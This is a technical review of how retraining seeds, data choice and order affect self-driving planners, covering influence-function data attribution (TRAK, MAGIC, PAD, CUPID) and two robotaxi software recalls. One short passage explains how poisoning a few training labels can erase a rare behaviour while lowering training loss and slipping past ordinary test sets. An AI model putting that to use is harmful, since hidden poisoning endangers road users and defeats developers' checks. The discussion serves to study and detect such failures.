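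Each figure averages three benchmark runs of one trained network, so some of the differences may be due to the training seed. In the new town under familiar weather, the 100-hour version did slightly better on empty roads than the version trained on less data, at 72% against 66%. Without ImageNet pretraining, the best results came from 100 hours, though they remained below those of the pretrained planner with less data. The experiment shows that adding hours of the same kind of driving can strengthen a shortcut, but it doesn't show that more data is harmful in general.

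### Has the spread shrunk?

Recent papers report much smaller differences in average scores. In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three copies each of their planner, MOVER, and an earlier one, ResWorld. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) describes two end-to-end planners, DiffusionDrive and LTF, each trained three times on each of two training sets. *CLOVER* (2026) gives results for three copies. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of Pluto, a planner that receives object positions and a map instead of camera images. All the scores below run from 0 to 100.

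| Planner | Test | Best copy minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| ResWorld | Bench2Drive, successful routes | 2.3 |
| MOVER | Bench2Drive, successful routes | 2.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | NAVSIM v1 | up to 1.2 |
| LTF | NAVSIM v1 | up to 2.0 |
| CLOVER | NAVSIM v1 | under 0.02 |
| Pluto | nuPlan, other traffic replayed | 0.9 |
| Pluto | nuPlan, other traffic reacts | 2.3 |

Averages seem to have become steadier, but the tests differ too much from the 2019 one to show how large the change is. NAVSIM v1 scores a short path that the planner can't revise, so small differences between copies have no time to build up. The MOVER copies seem to share a pretrained base, and retraining the whole planner might produce more variation. For Pluto, the researchers used the best-scoring stage of each training run, which probably makes the copies look more alike.

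CLOVER's result is very stable. A difference of 0.02 points on NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes is equivalent to two or three scenes going from a perfect score to zero. Either the three copies drove almost identically or their gains and losses nearly cancelled, and the average score doesn't show which.

Many papers still report results from only one trained copy of a network, even though reported improvements are often no larger than the differences between copies. *Auto-JEPA* (2026), for example, states that its scores are not averages over retrained models. MOVER completed 1.2 percentage points more routes than a control version, averaged over three pairs of copies, but the 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 3.6, so Li, Jiang and colleagues describe the gain as statistically unresolved.

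*PRISM* (2026) reports that collision rates varied considerably between two training runs, so it compares planners mainly by L2 error. L2 error varies less between runs, but on nuScenes a planner can achieve a low L2 error without any input showing the road. A measure chosen for its stability may be insensitive to important differences between planners.

### Similar scores, different crashes

Li, Liu and colleagues also compared copies scene by scene. In 1,118 simulated scenes, one copy of Pluto collided in 42 and another in 43. Both copies collided in 23 scenes, and only one did in another 39, a difference that can't be seen from the totals alone. For PlanTF, a simpler planner, the totals were 84 and 73, with 38 scenes in common. The overlap is far greater than chance would produce, so some scenes are difficult for every copy. Still, in about two-thirds of the scenes where at least one copy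 crashed, the outcome depended on the seed.

The copies had nearly the same loss on recorded driving, and their open-loop scores differed by at most about two points within any type of scene. In closed loop, where small differences can build up, they differed by more than ten points in some types of scene.

The team used this by having two copies of Pluto alternate at every planning step. Of the 39 scenes in which just one copy had crashed, the pair crashed in nine. It also crashed in four scenes that both copies had handled safely. Alternating therefore helps overall, but the combined planner has failures of its own and needs to be tested even when both copies have performed well separately.

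Engineers use the term "scene-level regression" for a scene that a retrained model handles worse than the earlier one. *DriveAnchor* (2026) gives an example from a planner after its developers changed the training reward. The planner passed 215 more of the 21,082 test cases than before, a gain of one percentage point, because 969 cases went from failure to success and 754 went from success to failure.

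Some of those 754 regressions might have occurred even with the old reward and a new seed. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the seed by giving planners further training on nuPlan recordings and testing them in 56 simulated scenes. Two copies of a planner that differed only in the seed for this further training had different pass-or-fail results in 4 to 13 of the scenes, depending on the planner and the training method. The team therefore recommends comparing the number of regressions after an update with the number caused by changing the seed alone. This comparison helps to identify the cause, but a new crash is just as dangerous if the seed caused it.

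### Different parameters and the same test score

Engineers can't measure these changes by comparing parameters, because two copies of a network can drive identically with almost no parameter values in common. For example, one layer of CILRS has 256 units, which can be rearranged in more than $10^{506}$ ways without changing the output, as long as each unit keeps its connections. If a unit just replaces negative values with zero, doubling all its incoming parameters and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

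Retrained copies of a network are seldom exact rearrangements of each other. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) compares training to a complex physical system in which a small initial difference can grow over time, as it does when two balls are placed on either side of a roof's ridge. Stein and Raidl argue that some of this sensitivity may be impossible to remove without changing how networks learn.

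A small example shows how the starting point can decide what a network relies on. Suppose a predictor estimates whether an oncoming car will turn right. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the car is in the right-turn lane, $x_2$ is 1 if it is signalling right, and both are otherwise 0. The output is

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

In the recordings, every car in the lane signals and turns, and no other car signals or turns. Any parameters with $w_1+w_2=1$ then predict perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. A copy that starts at (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts at (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9).

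Both copies have zero error on any test set with the same pattern. But if a car in the right-turn lane is not signalling, the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. A planner using the first would expect the car to turn, while one using the second would expect it to go straight on. The training procedure can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In one of their experiments, image classifiers trained with different seeds had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but differed much more on pixelated ones.

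A few recordings of cars that turned from the lane without signalling would determine the weights, because they require $w_1=1$ and therefore $w_2=0$, whereas a million more recordings of cars that both use the lane and signal would not. This also helps to explain why 90 more hours of data from the same town improved CILRS so little. When engineers add data to fix a planner's behaviour, they need to include scenes where cues that always appeared together in the old data appear separately.

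### Changing the data on purpose

To attribute a change in behaviour to the data, researchers need to train several copies of the network on each training set, using different seeds. *Don't Test Where You Trained* does this with NAVSIM's original training set and one from a geographic split, which separates the places used for training and testing. DiffusionDrive scored 6.0 points higher when trained on the original set, and the gap was between 5.4 and 6.6 points in all nine pairings of copies. LTF's gap averaged 3.8 points and was never below 2.8. The choice of data therefore mattered more than the seed. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points where the original set included a drive through the same place and only 0.7 elsewhere, so part of the usual NAVSIM score seems to reflect familiarity with particular streets.

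The order of the data can matter as much as its content. Li, Mao and colleagues trained Diffusion Planner on seven groups of recordings, one after another, updating only small added layers. Its score fell from 0.82 out of 1 to 0.32 with one random seed and 0.36 with another. When they reversed the order of the groups, the final score was 0.78, and when they mixed all the groups together, it was 0.82.

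Training on a group labelled "stationary" did most of the damage. When that group came last, there was no later training to repair the planner. Mixing in a few hundred stored examples from each earlier group kept the score between 0.79 and 0.83 in all three sequential runs. The team left out a form of parameter averaging that the planner's developers use, so the training recipe may partly explain the collapse. Even so, the same data can produce a planner that drives well or badly depending on the order in which the network is trained on it.

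In *The Importance of Balanced Data Sets*, Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) studied how imbalanced training data affects networks that predict a vehicle's position over the next five seconds on German highways. Only 8% of their examples had a lane change in those five seconds. They trained each network once on all examples and once on only the 14% with a lane change in either the past or the future.

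Training only on lane changes generally made predictions worse over the full range of driving. On lane changes themselves, it clearly improved the sideways predictions of networks whose input described the surrounding vehicles, but made little difference for a network that received only the target vehicle's own positions. The effect of a training set therefore depends partly on the network's input. The lane-change set was also only about a seventh as large, so the comparison does not separate the effect of its content from that of its size. Mirus and colleagues suggest that a set with equal numbers of lane-change and straight-driving examples would work better, but they did not train a network on one.

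When recordings are scarce, engineers can also restrict the network directly. In *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, Mo, Shi and Di (2020) trained networks to predict a driver's acceleration from the gap to the car in front, the difference in speed and the driver's own speed. During training, they also compared the network's output with an established traffic formula in situations for which they had no recordings, and penalised disagreement. The resulting networks improved most on ordinary ones when data was sparse. Because the formula guides the network where recordings are missing, the network may reproduce the formula's errors in those situations.

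Altering scenes during training can make a network less sensitive to such changes later, but it sometimes lowers accuracy on unaltered scenes, as happened when the Waymo team randomly removed background agents.

Maliciously changing even a few training examples, known as poisoning, can have a large effect. In the one-parameter model of the right-turn lane, relabelling the two exceptions, 2% of the data, has the same effect as removing them, so the model gives going straight on a probability of zero. The training loss also falls to zero, which makes the model look better than before. A correctly labelled test set would reveal the problem only if it included a car that went straight on, and about two-thirds of random samples of 20 cars would include none. Real networks are harder to analyse, but underspecification exposes them to the same danger, because a change that affects only rare scenes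 may not show up in the test score.

### Does an explanation hold for the next copy?

The lane-and-signal example also shows how retraining can change an explanation. For a car that is in the lane and signalling, integrated gradients and the Shapley value, with a baseline of zero, both give the lane 0.9 of the credit in the first copy and 0.1 in the second. Both attributions are correct because the copies rely on different cues. An engineer who had examined only the first copy could not tell from its attribution or test score what the second would rely on.

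The most direct evidence from driving comes from Jost and colleagues, who found that five copies of QEANet hardly agreed about which neighbouring agents had helped their predictions. This may overstate the practical problem if many neighbours had tiny effects, since a small change between copies can turn a slight benefit into a slight harm. Comparing only the neighbours with large effects would show whether the copies at least agree about the ones that matter most.

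Broader conclusions seem to survive retraining better. In the zero-speed tests on nuScenes, the published VAD and two versions retrained by other teams all depended heavily on measured speed. This is one design on one dataset, but it suggests that "the planner depends on its speed input" is safer to apply to a retrained copy than "the planner waited because of this car".

Findings about internal features are harder to transfer to a retrained network, because its units don't correspond in any fixed way to those of the original. Motzkus and Bernhard improved GTRS's benchmark score by setting three numbered autoencoder features to zero. If GTRS were retrained, features with the same numbers would probably represent something else, so an engineer would have to train a new autoencoder, find the harmful features again and repeat the test.

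Differences between retrained copies don't make an attribution less useful for a crash investigation, provided it comes from the copy that was driving. They are a serious problem if a company uses the same attribution as evidence about its next release. Engineers could train several copies and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them, but they would still have to check the copy they deploy. Training several copies is also expensive, and retraining for every possible change to the data is infeasible, so researchers try to estimate the effects of these changes without retraining.

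## Influence functions and the value of single training examples

An influence function estimates how a network's trained parameters, and therefore its outputs, would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. The idea comes from robust statistics, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews its use in deep learning. The method needs only the trained network and some derivatives, so an engineer can score every recording in the training set without retraining.

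### Derivation from a gradient of zero

At the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average training loss $L(\theta)$, the gradient of $L$ is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. If we give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the new gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

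This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. At $\epsilon=0$ this gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The example's gradient gives the direction in which it pushes the parameters, and $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a change in their values. The parameters move furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because moving that way raises the loss on the other examples only slightly.

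Each of the $n$ examples has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. By the chain rule, an output $f$ then changes by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The product of $\nabla f$ and $H^{-1}$ is the same for every training example, so the engineer computes it only once. She then computes one gradient and one dot product for each example.

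### Leverage in a fit to four points

An influence-function estimate can be far off even in a model with one parameter. Suppose we fit $y=\theta x$ to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 6), with half the squared error as the loss. The best fit is $\theta=\sum xy/\sum x^2=38/30=1.267$. Without the last point it is $14/14=1$, a change of −0.267.

For the influence estimate, the last point's error is $6-4(1.267)=0.933$, so its gradient is $-4(0.933)=-3.73$. The Hessian is $30/4=7.5$. The predicted change is therefore $\tfrac14(-3.73)/7.5=-0.124$, less than half the true one.

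| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated change in $\theta$ | True change in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| (2, 2) | 0.13 | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| (3, 3) | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| (4, 6) | 0.53 | −0.124 | −0.267 |

The error depends on the point's leverage, $h=x^2/\sum x^2$, which is its share of the total curvature. The last point supplies 16 of the 30 units of curvature. The estimate uses all 30 units, but only 14 remain after the point is removed. In this model, dividing the estimate by $1-h$ gives the exact answer, $-0.124/0.467=-0.267$.

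Adding a point produces the opposite error. With $\theta$ fitted to the first three points, the formula predicts that adding (4, 6) will raise $\theta$ by 0.571. The actual increase is only 0.267, because the new point also adds curvature that limits its own effect.

In a driving dataset, examples with high leverage are those that few others resemble, so influence estimates are least reliable for the rare scenes that engineers care about most. Adding up estimates for a group also introduces error. In the one-parameter model of the right-turn lane, the estimates for removing the two cars that went straight on sum to 0.0196, which would raise $p$ from 0.98 to 0.9996. Retraining without those cars raises it to 1, so the retrained model gives a probability of zero that a car goes straight on, while the estimate implies one in 2,500.

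### Flat directions and unfinished training

The derivation assumes that $H$ has an inverse, which requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around a single minimum. Deep networks, however, usually have many equally good solutions next to one another. Wang, Wang and Ban illustrate this in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) with a network that outputs $w_1w_2x$ and is trained on the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). Every pair with $w_1w_2=2$ fits perfectly, so the solutions form a curve along which the loss is flat, and $H$ has no inverse. If both inputs shrink by a fifth, the solutions move to the curve $w_1w_2=2.5$, and no single point on it is the correct new position for the old parameters.

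Wang and Ban's team therefore estimates how the whole set of nearby solutions moves. For fully connected networks that meet certain conditions, they prove that a small change in the training inputs shifts this set by at most a fixed multiple of the change. They also tested the method on ResNet56, an image classifier. Altering one training image raised the network's loss on that image from near zero to 0.0041. Moving the parameters as the method predicted reduced the loss to 0.000019 without retraining.

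A network's behaviour can change a great deal even when the set of solutions barely changes, because a new training run may end at a different solution in the set. The copy that relied on the lane and the copy that relied on the turn signal were both solutions to the same training data. The bound would hold for both, but an engineer could not use it to predict which one a training run would produce.

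Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, where the loss may still curve downwards in some directions. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the standard fix, which replaces $H$ with an approximation that has no downward curvature and then adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. This guarantees an inverse, but the result depends on the chosen value of $\lambda$.

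### TRAK and MAGIC

To test influence estimates, researchers train networks on many random subsets of the data. They predict each network's output by adding the influence scores of the examples in its subset, then compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) found that earlier influence estimates did poorly on this test for standard image and language networks. Methods that trained thousands of networks did well but required too much computation.

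Their compromise, TRAK, treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near the trained values, which makes the problem much like the four-point fit. It then multiplies each example's gradient by a fixed random matrix, which reduces the gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It applies the influence formula to these compressed gradients and averages the results over several trained networks. On the benchmarks, TRAK could match the most computation-heavy methods with between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation.

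In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much error each step of TRAK introduces. Both the linear approximation and the compression can cause large errors, especially if the compressed gradients are much shorter than the originals. TRAK therefore does not preserve the exact ranking of examples, but it does separate strongly influential examples from weak ones. The main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many deep networks.

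Randomness in training sets another limit. If $\hat f$ is a method's prediction and $f$ the output after an actual retraining, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\text{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which is the run-to-run variation of the network itself. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove this variation by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, which makes training deterministic. They then ask only how this particular network would have turned out with different data. MAGIC works backwards through every training step to compute the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight.

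When the team dropped a random 1% of the training images for a small classifier, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the alternatives did no better than guessing. The comparison puts TRAK at a disadvantage because it was meant to predict the average over training runs. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the team dropped more data, up to 20%, because even an exact derivative is accurate only for small changes.

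For each output the engineer wants to explain, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. This may be practical for a crash investigator, who has one network and one decision to examine, and MAGIC measures what the investigator needs to know, which is how a recording affected the network that was driving. A developer choosing data for the next release needs an average over possible runs, and so must repeat the calculation with several seeds. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and with many standard training recipes it does not.

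Methods that need less computation follow the training steps approximately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that most of one such method's avoidable error came from a formula that assumed SGD, a simple rule for updating parameters. Most modern networks instead use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from earlier steps. To check the method's scores, the team left an example out of one update, continued the same training run and measured the change in loss. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these measured effects.

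| Network | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right formula always improved the estimates, but they were still badly wrong when the training steps were large. Each step after the removal also added its own error, so the effect of an example removed early in a long run is the hardest to estimate.

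### Scoring 208,413 synthetic demonstrations

In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to planners. They start with 208,413 synthetic demonstrations, which programs acting as expert drivers produced in simulation. Such data can supply situations that real recordings lack, but some of it may train a planner to drive badly. They aim to select the demonstrations that help a given planner.

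The team tested DiffusionDrive, LTF and MeanFuser. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 noisy candidate paths and refines them, LTF outputs one path directly, and MeanFuser combines eight proposals. For each planner, PAD works as follows:

1. Train the planner on real recordings only.
2. Run it on 4,000 real calibration scenes kept out of that training, and convert its EPDMS $s_j$ in each scene into a weight $A_j=(s_j-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Scenes with above-average scores get positive weights.
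3. For every calibration scene and every synthetic demonstration, compute the gradient of the planning loss with respect to the parameters of the planner's last part, which produces the path. Compress each gradient to 2,048 numbers, as in TRAK.
4. Estimate the curvature $\hat G$ from the compressed gradients of 4,000 real training examples (2,000 for MeanFuser), with damping.
5. Score demonstration $i$, with compressed gradient $\phi_i$, as

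$$\psi_i=\phi_i^{\top}\,\hat G^{-1}\sum_{j}A_j\,\phi_j^{\text{cal}}$$

6. Add the demonstrations with the highest scores to the real data and train the whole planner again.

The sum over calibration scenes is the same for every demonstration, so PAD computes it once instead of comparing each of the 208,413 demonstrations with each of the 4,000 scenes.

The calibration gradients describe how to bring the planner closer to the recorded human path. The weight $A_j$ is negative in scenes where the planner scored below average, so a demonstration loses value if it would teach the planner to drive more like the human in such a scene. For example, if the planner turns across an oncoming car where the human waited, a demonstration that would teach it to wait counts as harmful for that scene.

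*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses similar weights for robot arms, but with the gradients of the robot's own actions. A negative weight then makes the actions that led to a failure less likely, which is what an engineer wants. Xu and colleagues describe their version as favouring demonstrations that resemble the patterns behind the planner's better results, and note that $\psi$ is not a gradient of the EPDMS. The derivation alone therefore gives little reason to expect that a high $\psi$ means better driving, so the evidence for PAD has to come from its experiments.

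### Removing a fifth of the pool at a time

In the most direct experiment, the team sorted the pool by DiffusionDrive's scores and split it into five groups of about 41,700 demonstrations each. They removed one group at a time, retrained the planner from the same starting network for 20 passes through the data, and compared it with a planner trained on the full pool, which scored 84.31.

| Group removed | Change in EPDMS | 95% interval | Change in extended comfort |
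|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | +0.70 | +0.24 to +1.16 | +4.84 |
| Second lowest | +1.41 | +0.97 to +1.85 | +4.47 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.52 to +0.42 | +0.53 |
| Second highest | −0.40 | −0.86 to +0.07 | −5.72 |
| Highest scores | −1.30 | −1.76 to −0.86 | −14.95 |

The groups follow the order PAD predicts, except that the lowest-scoring group did less harm than the one above it. The rank correlation between a group's average score and the effect of removing it is −0.90. With five groups, 5 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least this strong in the predicted direction, so chance alone would produce one about 4% of the time.

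The intervals are too narrow because they come from resampling the test scenes and leave out variation between training runs, as each planner was trained only once. Three copies of DiffusionDrive that differed only in the seed scored up to 1.2 points apart on NAVSIM v1, nearly as much as the largest effects here. Starting every run from the same network probably reduces this variation, and repeating the removal of a random fifth of the training examples several times would have shown by how much.

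Removing the highest-valued group lowered extended comfort, shown in the last column, by 14.95 points. Extended comfort makes up 2/16 of the averaged part of the EPDMS, so this fall alone could lower the overall score by up to 1.9 points, more than the whole loss from removing the group. Without these demonstrations, the planner was slightly better at staying on the drivable area and only slightly worse at avoiding collisions, so they seem to have contributed more to a smooth ride than to safety. Removing the second-lowest group improved safety, raising the collision score by 0.78 and the drivable-area score by 0.72.

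### Training on the best quarter

Xu and colleagues then trained DiffusionDrive for 100 passes through the real data plus various parts of the pool.

| Synthetic data added | EPDMS, navtest | EPDMS, navhard | Progress, navtest | Drivable area, navtest | Extended comfort, navtest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 27.9 | 87.6 | 96.3 | 88.0 |
| All | 85.5 | 31.3 | 96.5 | 95.3 | 76.5 |
| Random quarter | 85.7 | 29.2 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 79.0 |
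| PAD's top quarter | 88.3 | 32.9 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 87.9 |

The paper's main result is a gain from 84.8 to 88.3 on navtest. Most of this gain comes from progress, which a random quarter of the data raised just as much. PAD's quarter differs from the random one in comfort and in staying on the road.

The progress scores in the paper's navtest results look inconsistent. They cluster around 87 or 96, with almost nothing in between. DiffusionDrive scores in the lower cluster when trained without synthetic data. LTF and MeanFuser score in the upper cluster without it, at 95.1 and 96.4, but drop to 87.1 and 87.4 with all of it. It is hard to see why the same data would raise one planner's progress so much and lower the others' so much. Scoring with two different versions of the software would explain the pattern.

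If that is the reason, the comparisons between clusters are misleading. Nine points of progress are worth between two and three points of EPDMS, so the gain of 3.5 would shrink to less than one. On navtest, LTF and MeanFuser would also do better with the full pool than with PAD's top quarter. The comparison with the random quarter is safer because both results are in the same cluster and both planners saw the same amount of data. PAD's advantage over the random quarter is 2.6 points on navtest and 3.7 on navhard, which is larger than the usual difference between copies. The selection therefore seems to help DiffusionDrive, though by less than the headline result suggests.

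On navhard, where the progress scores show no such split, PAD's results for the other planners are mixed. LTF scored 28.8 with its top quarter of the pool and 28.4 with the full pool, while MeanFuser scored 30.3 and 30.7. On both navhard and navtest, LTF and MeanFuser did best with three-quarters of the pool, and DiffusionDrive did best with a quarter. Xu and colleagues conclude that the ideal amount depends on the planner. The agreement between the test sets is weaker support for this conclusion than it seems, because the researchers scored the same trained networks on both.

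### Scenes that get worse

Xu and colleagues also looked for regressions in individual scenes, counting a navtest scene as degraded if its EPDMS was lower than with the planner trained only on real data.

| Planner | Scenes degraded, full pool | Scenes degraded, PAD's top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 32.2% | 11.6% |
| LTF | 44.9% | 11.8% |
| MeanFuser | 51.0% | 13.4% |

These differences are large, but the count includes even tiny decreases, and the suspected scoring mismatch could inflate the differences. If the full-pool versions of LTF and MeanFuser lost nine points of progress only because of the software, many of their scenes would count as degraded even though the driving was no worse. The paper also doesn't report the share of degraded scenes for a random quarter, or for a planner retrained on the same data with a new seed, so part of the remaining 11.6% to 13.4% may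 not come from the added data.

The removal experiment gives a more worrying result for severe failures, which the team defines as drops of more than 50 points in a scene. Compared with the full-pool planner, removing the most valuable group degraded 3,611 scenes, 411 of them severely. Removing either of the two least valuable groups degraded fewer scenes, between 2,508 and 2,721, but between 310 and 418 of them severely. Removing data that PAD had correctly marked as harmful on average could therefore cause as many severe failures as removing the best data. PAD's scores predicted the average effect much better than they predicted severe failures.

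### Does a demonstration's value depend on the planner?

Xu and colleagues scored the same pool of demonstrations separately for each planner and found almost no agreement, with rank correlations between planners of 0.026 to 0.107. Of the demonstrations in the top quarter for at least one planner in a pair, 14.6% to 15.5% were in the top quarter for both. They conclude that a demonstration's value is specific to the planner.

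Two quarters chosen at random would share 1/16 of the pool and together cover 7/16, an overlap of 0.143. The planners' choices therefore agree barely more than chance. About 26% of one planner's top quarter is also in another's, compared with 25% for random choices. We would expect this if value depended entirely on the planner, but also if the scores were mostly noise.

Noise could come from several sources. The planning losses of DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser involve random draws, and according to the supplement, the team used only one draw per demonstration. The team also used only one random matrix for compression and one training seed. Tong and colleagues showed that TRAK-style scores also do not preserve exact rankings.

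To separate the explanations, the team would have to score the pool twice for the same planner, using a new seed, matrix and draw the second time, and compare the two sets of scores. The supplement reports no such comparison. If repeated scores for one planner correlated at only 0.1, scores for two planners would also correlate at about 0.1 even if each demonstration had the same true value for both. But if repeated scores correlated at 0.9, the low agreement between planners would be strong evidence for the paper's claim.

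The removal test and the advantage over a random quarter suggest that the scores contain some signal. But each group in the removal test averages over about 41,700 demonstrations, so even a faint signal would put the groups in roughly the right order. The scores could therefore work well for large groups and still be nearly worthless for single demonstrations.

Another test would be to train one planner on the quarter chosen for a different planner. If it performed as well as it did on its own quarter, the differences in the rankings would not matter much. Agia and colleagues tried something similar with robot arms. They chose demonstrations using small networks that each learned one task. Training $\pi_0$, a large general-purpose robot model, on the chosen data improved it too. They explain that clumsy or unreliable demonstrations are likely to be bad for any network. The result comes from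 a few tasks with deliberately mixed data, but it shows that at least some of a demonstration's value can carry over to a very different network.

### Tracing failures to demonstrations

PAD's calibration gradients measure imitation of a human path, which is only loosely related to whether a drive ends well. CUPID instead uses the results of $m$ complete attempts at a task by the robot. Each attempt $\tau$ gets a result $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success or −1 for failure. To calculate a demonstration's influence, CUPID adds up its effect on the probability of each action the robot took in an attempt, multiplies the sum by $R(\tau)$, and averages over all attempts.

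In one experiment, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book was stacked on top of it and horizontally if not. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. The robot learned this shortcut and often pulled horizontally against white even when there was a book on top, so the top book fell. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. CUPID gave low scores to the horizontal pulls against white, and after the team filtered the data and retrained the robot, it succeeded in 84%.

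Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, trace violations of safety limits to training demonstrations. The first of their three scores replaces the imitation loss with a smoothed measure of how far the controller exceeds its limits. The second gives more weight to early moments, and the third to moments when the physical system would amplify a small error. They planted faulty demonstrations among 100 sound ones and tested whether the average of the three scores identified them.

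When 10% of the demonstrations for a heating and cooling system were faulty, the combined score ranked a faulty demonstration above a sound one with a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.50, or chance, for the standard influence function. The combined score did better in 18 of 24 settings. However, the controllers were tiny networks, and the six systems were all simulated and did not include a car. The results for a quadrotor drone also varied enormously across only three seeds.

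Applying CUPID to a planner would require a simulator that can reproduce the failure, because the method needs complete drives with known outcomes. In the simulated robot tasks, the ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 100 attempts, and the harder task needed the most attempts.

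## Two robotaxi recalls and the validation of changed software

Robotaxi companies in the United States report safety defects in their software to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The reports count as recalls, although the cars usually receive only new software. In some reports, the company blames a wrong prediction of how another vehicle would move. These reports are among the few public records of how companies repaired software that had mispredicted on the road.

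### A bus that hid its own front half

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was behind an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, as the bus pulled out of a stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which Cruise submitted, the car detected both sections at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus then slowed, the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (Cruise, *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*).

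The assumption was reasonable because the rear of a bus normally follows its front. But the software should not have relied on it when the car's sensors could detect the rear section slowing down.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release of January 12, 2023. It updated all 300 affected vehicles on March 25, two days after the crash, and filed the recall on April 3. The company pointed out that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another such collision, but only the miles since January 12 are relevant because earlier versions did not contain the fault. Cruise had already recalled its software once over a wrong prediction, after the left-turn crash of June 2022.

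### A pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backward-facing pickup. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, with the pickup angled into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records that both contacts were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

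Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. A towed vehicle normally lines up behind the vehicle pulling it, but this one stayed at an angle. Waymo does not disclose what path its software predicted for the pickup.

Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024, and filed the recall in February. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so nothing suggests that a recent release introduced the fault. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the second car to collide with the pickup was likely to repeat the first one's mistake, whereas a different human driver might have avoided it.

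### What the companies disclosed about the repairs

The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, and both companies left it as "not reported". Cruise's account of the bus is quite detailed, though. Its engineers probably got the details from the car's log of detected objects and predicted paths. That log would show that a prediction was wrong without any attribution method, but not necessarily why the software made it. Neither company mentions feature attribution, training-data attribution or any other specific method of diagnosis.

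They also do not disclose whether a neural network made the faulty prediction or whether they retrained one. Both describe the remedy only as a new software release. Engineers could have written the assumption about the bus by hand, or a network could have learned it from recordings. Two days is a short time to retrain and validate a network, though a little extra training on selected examples might fit.

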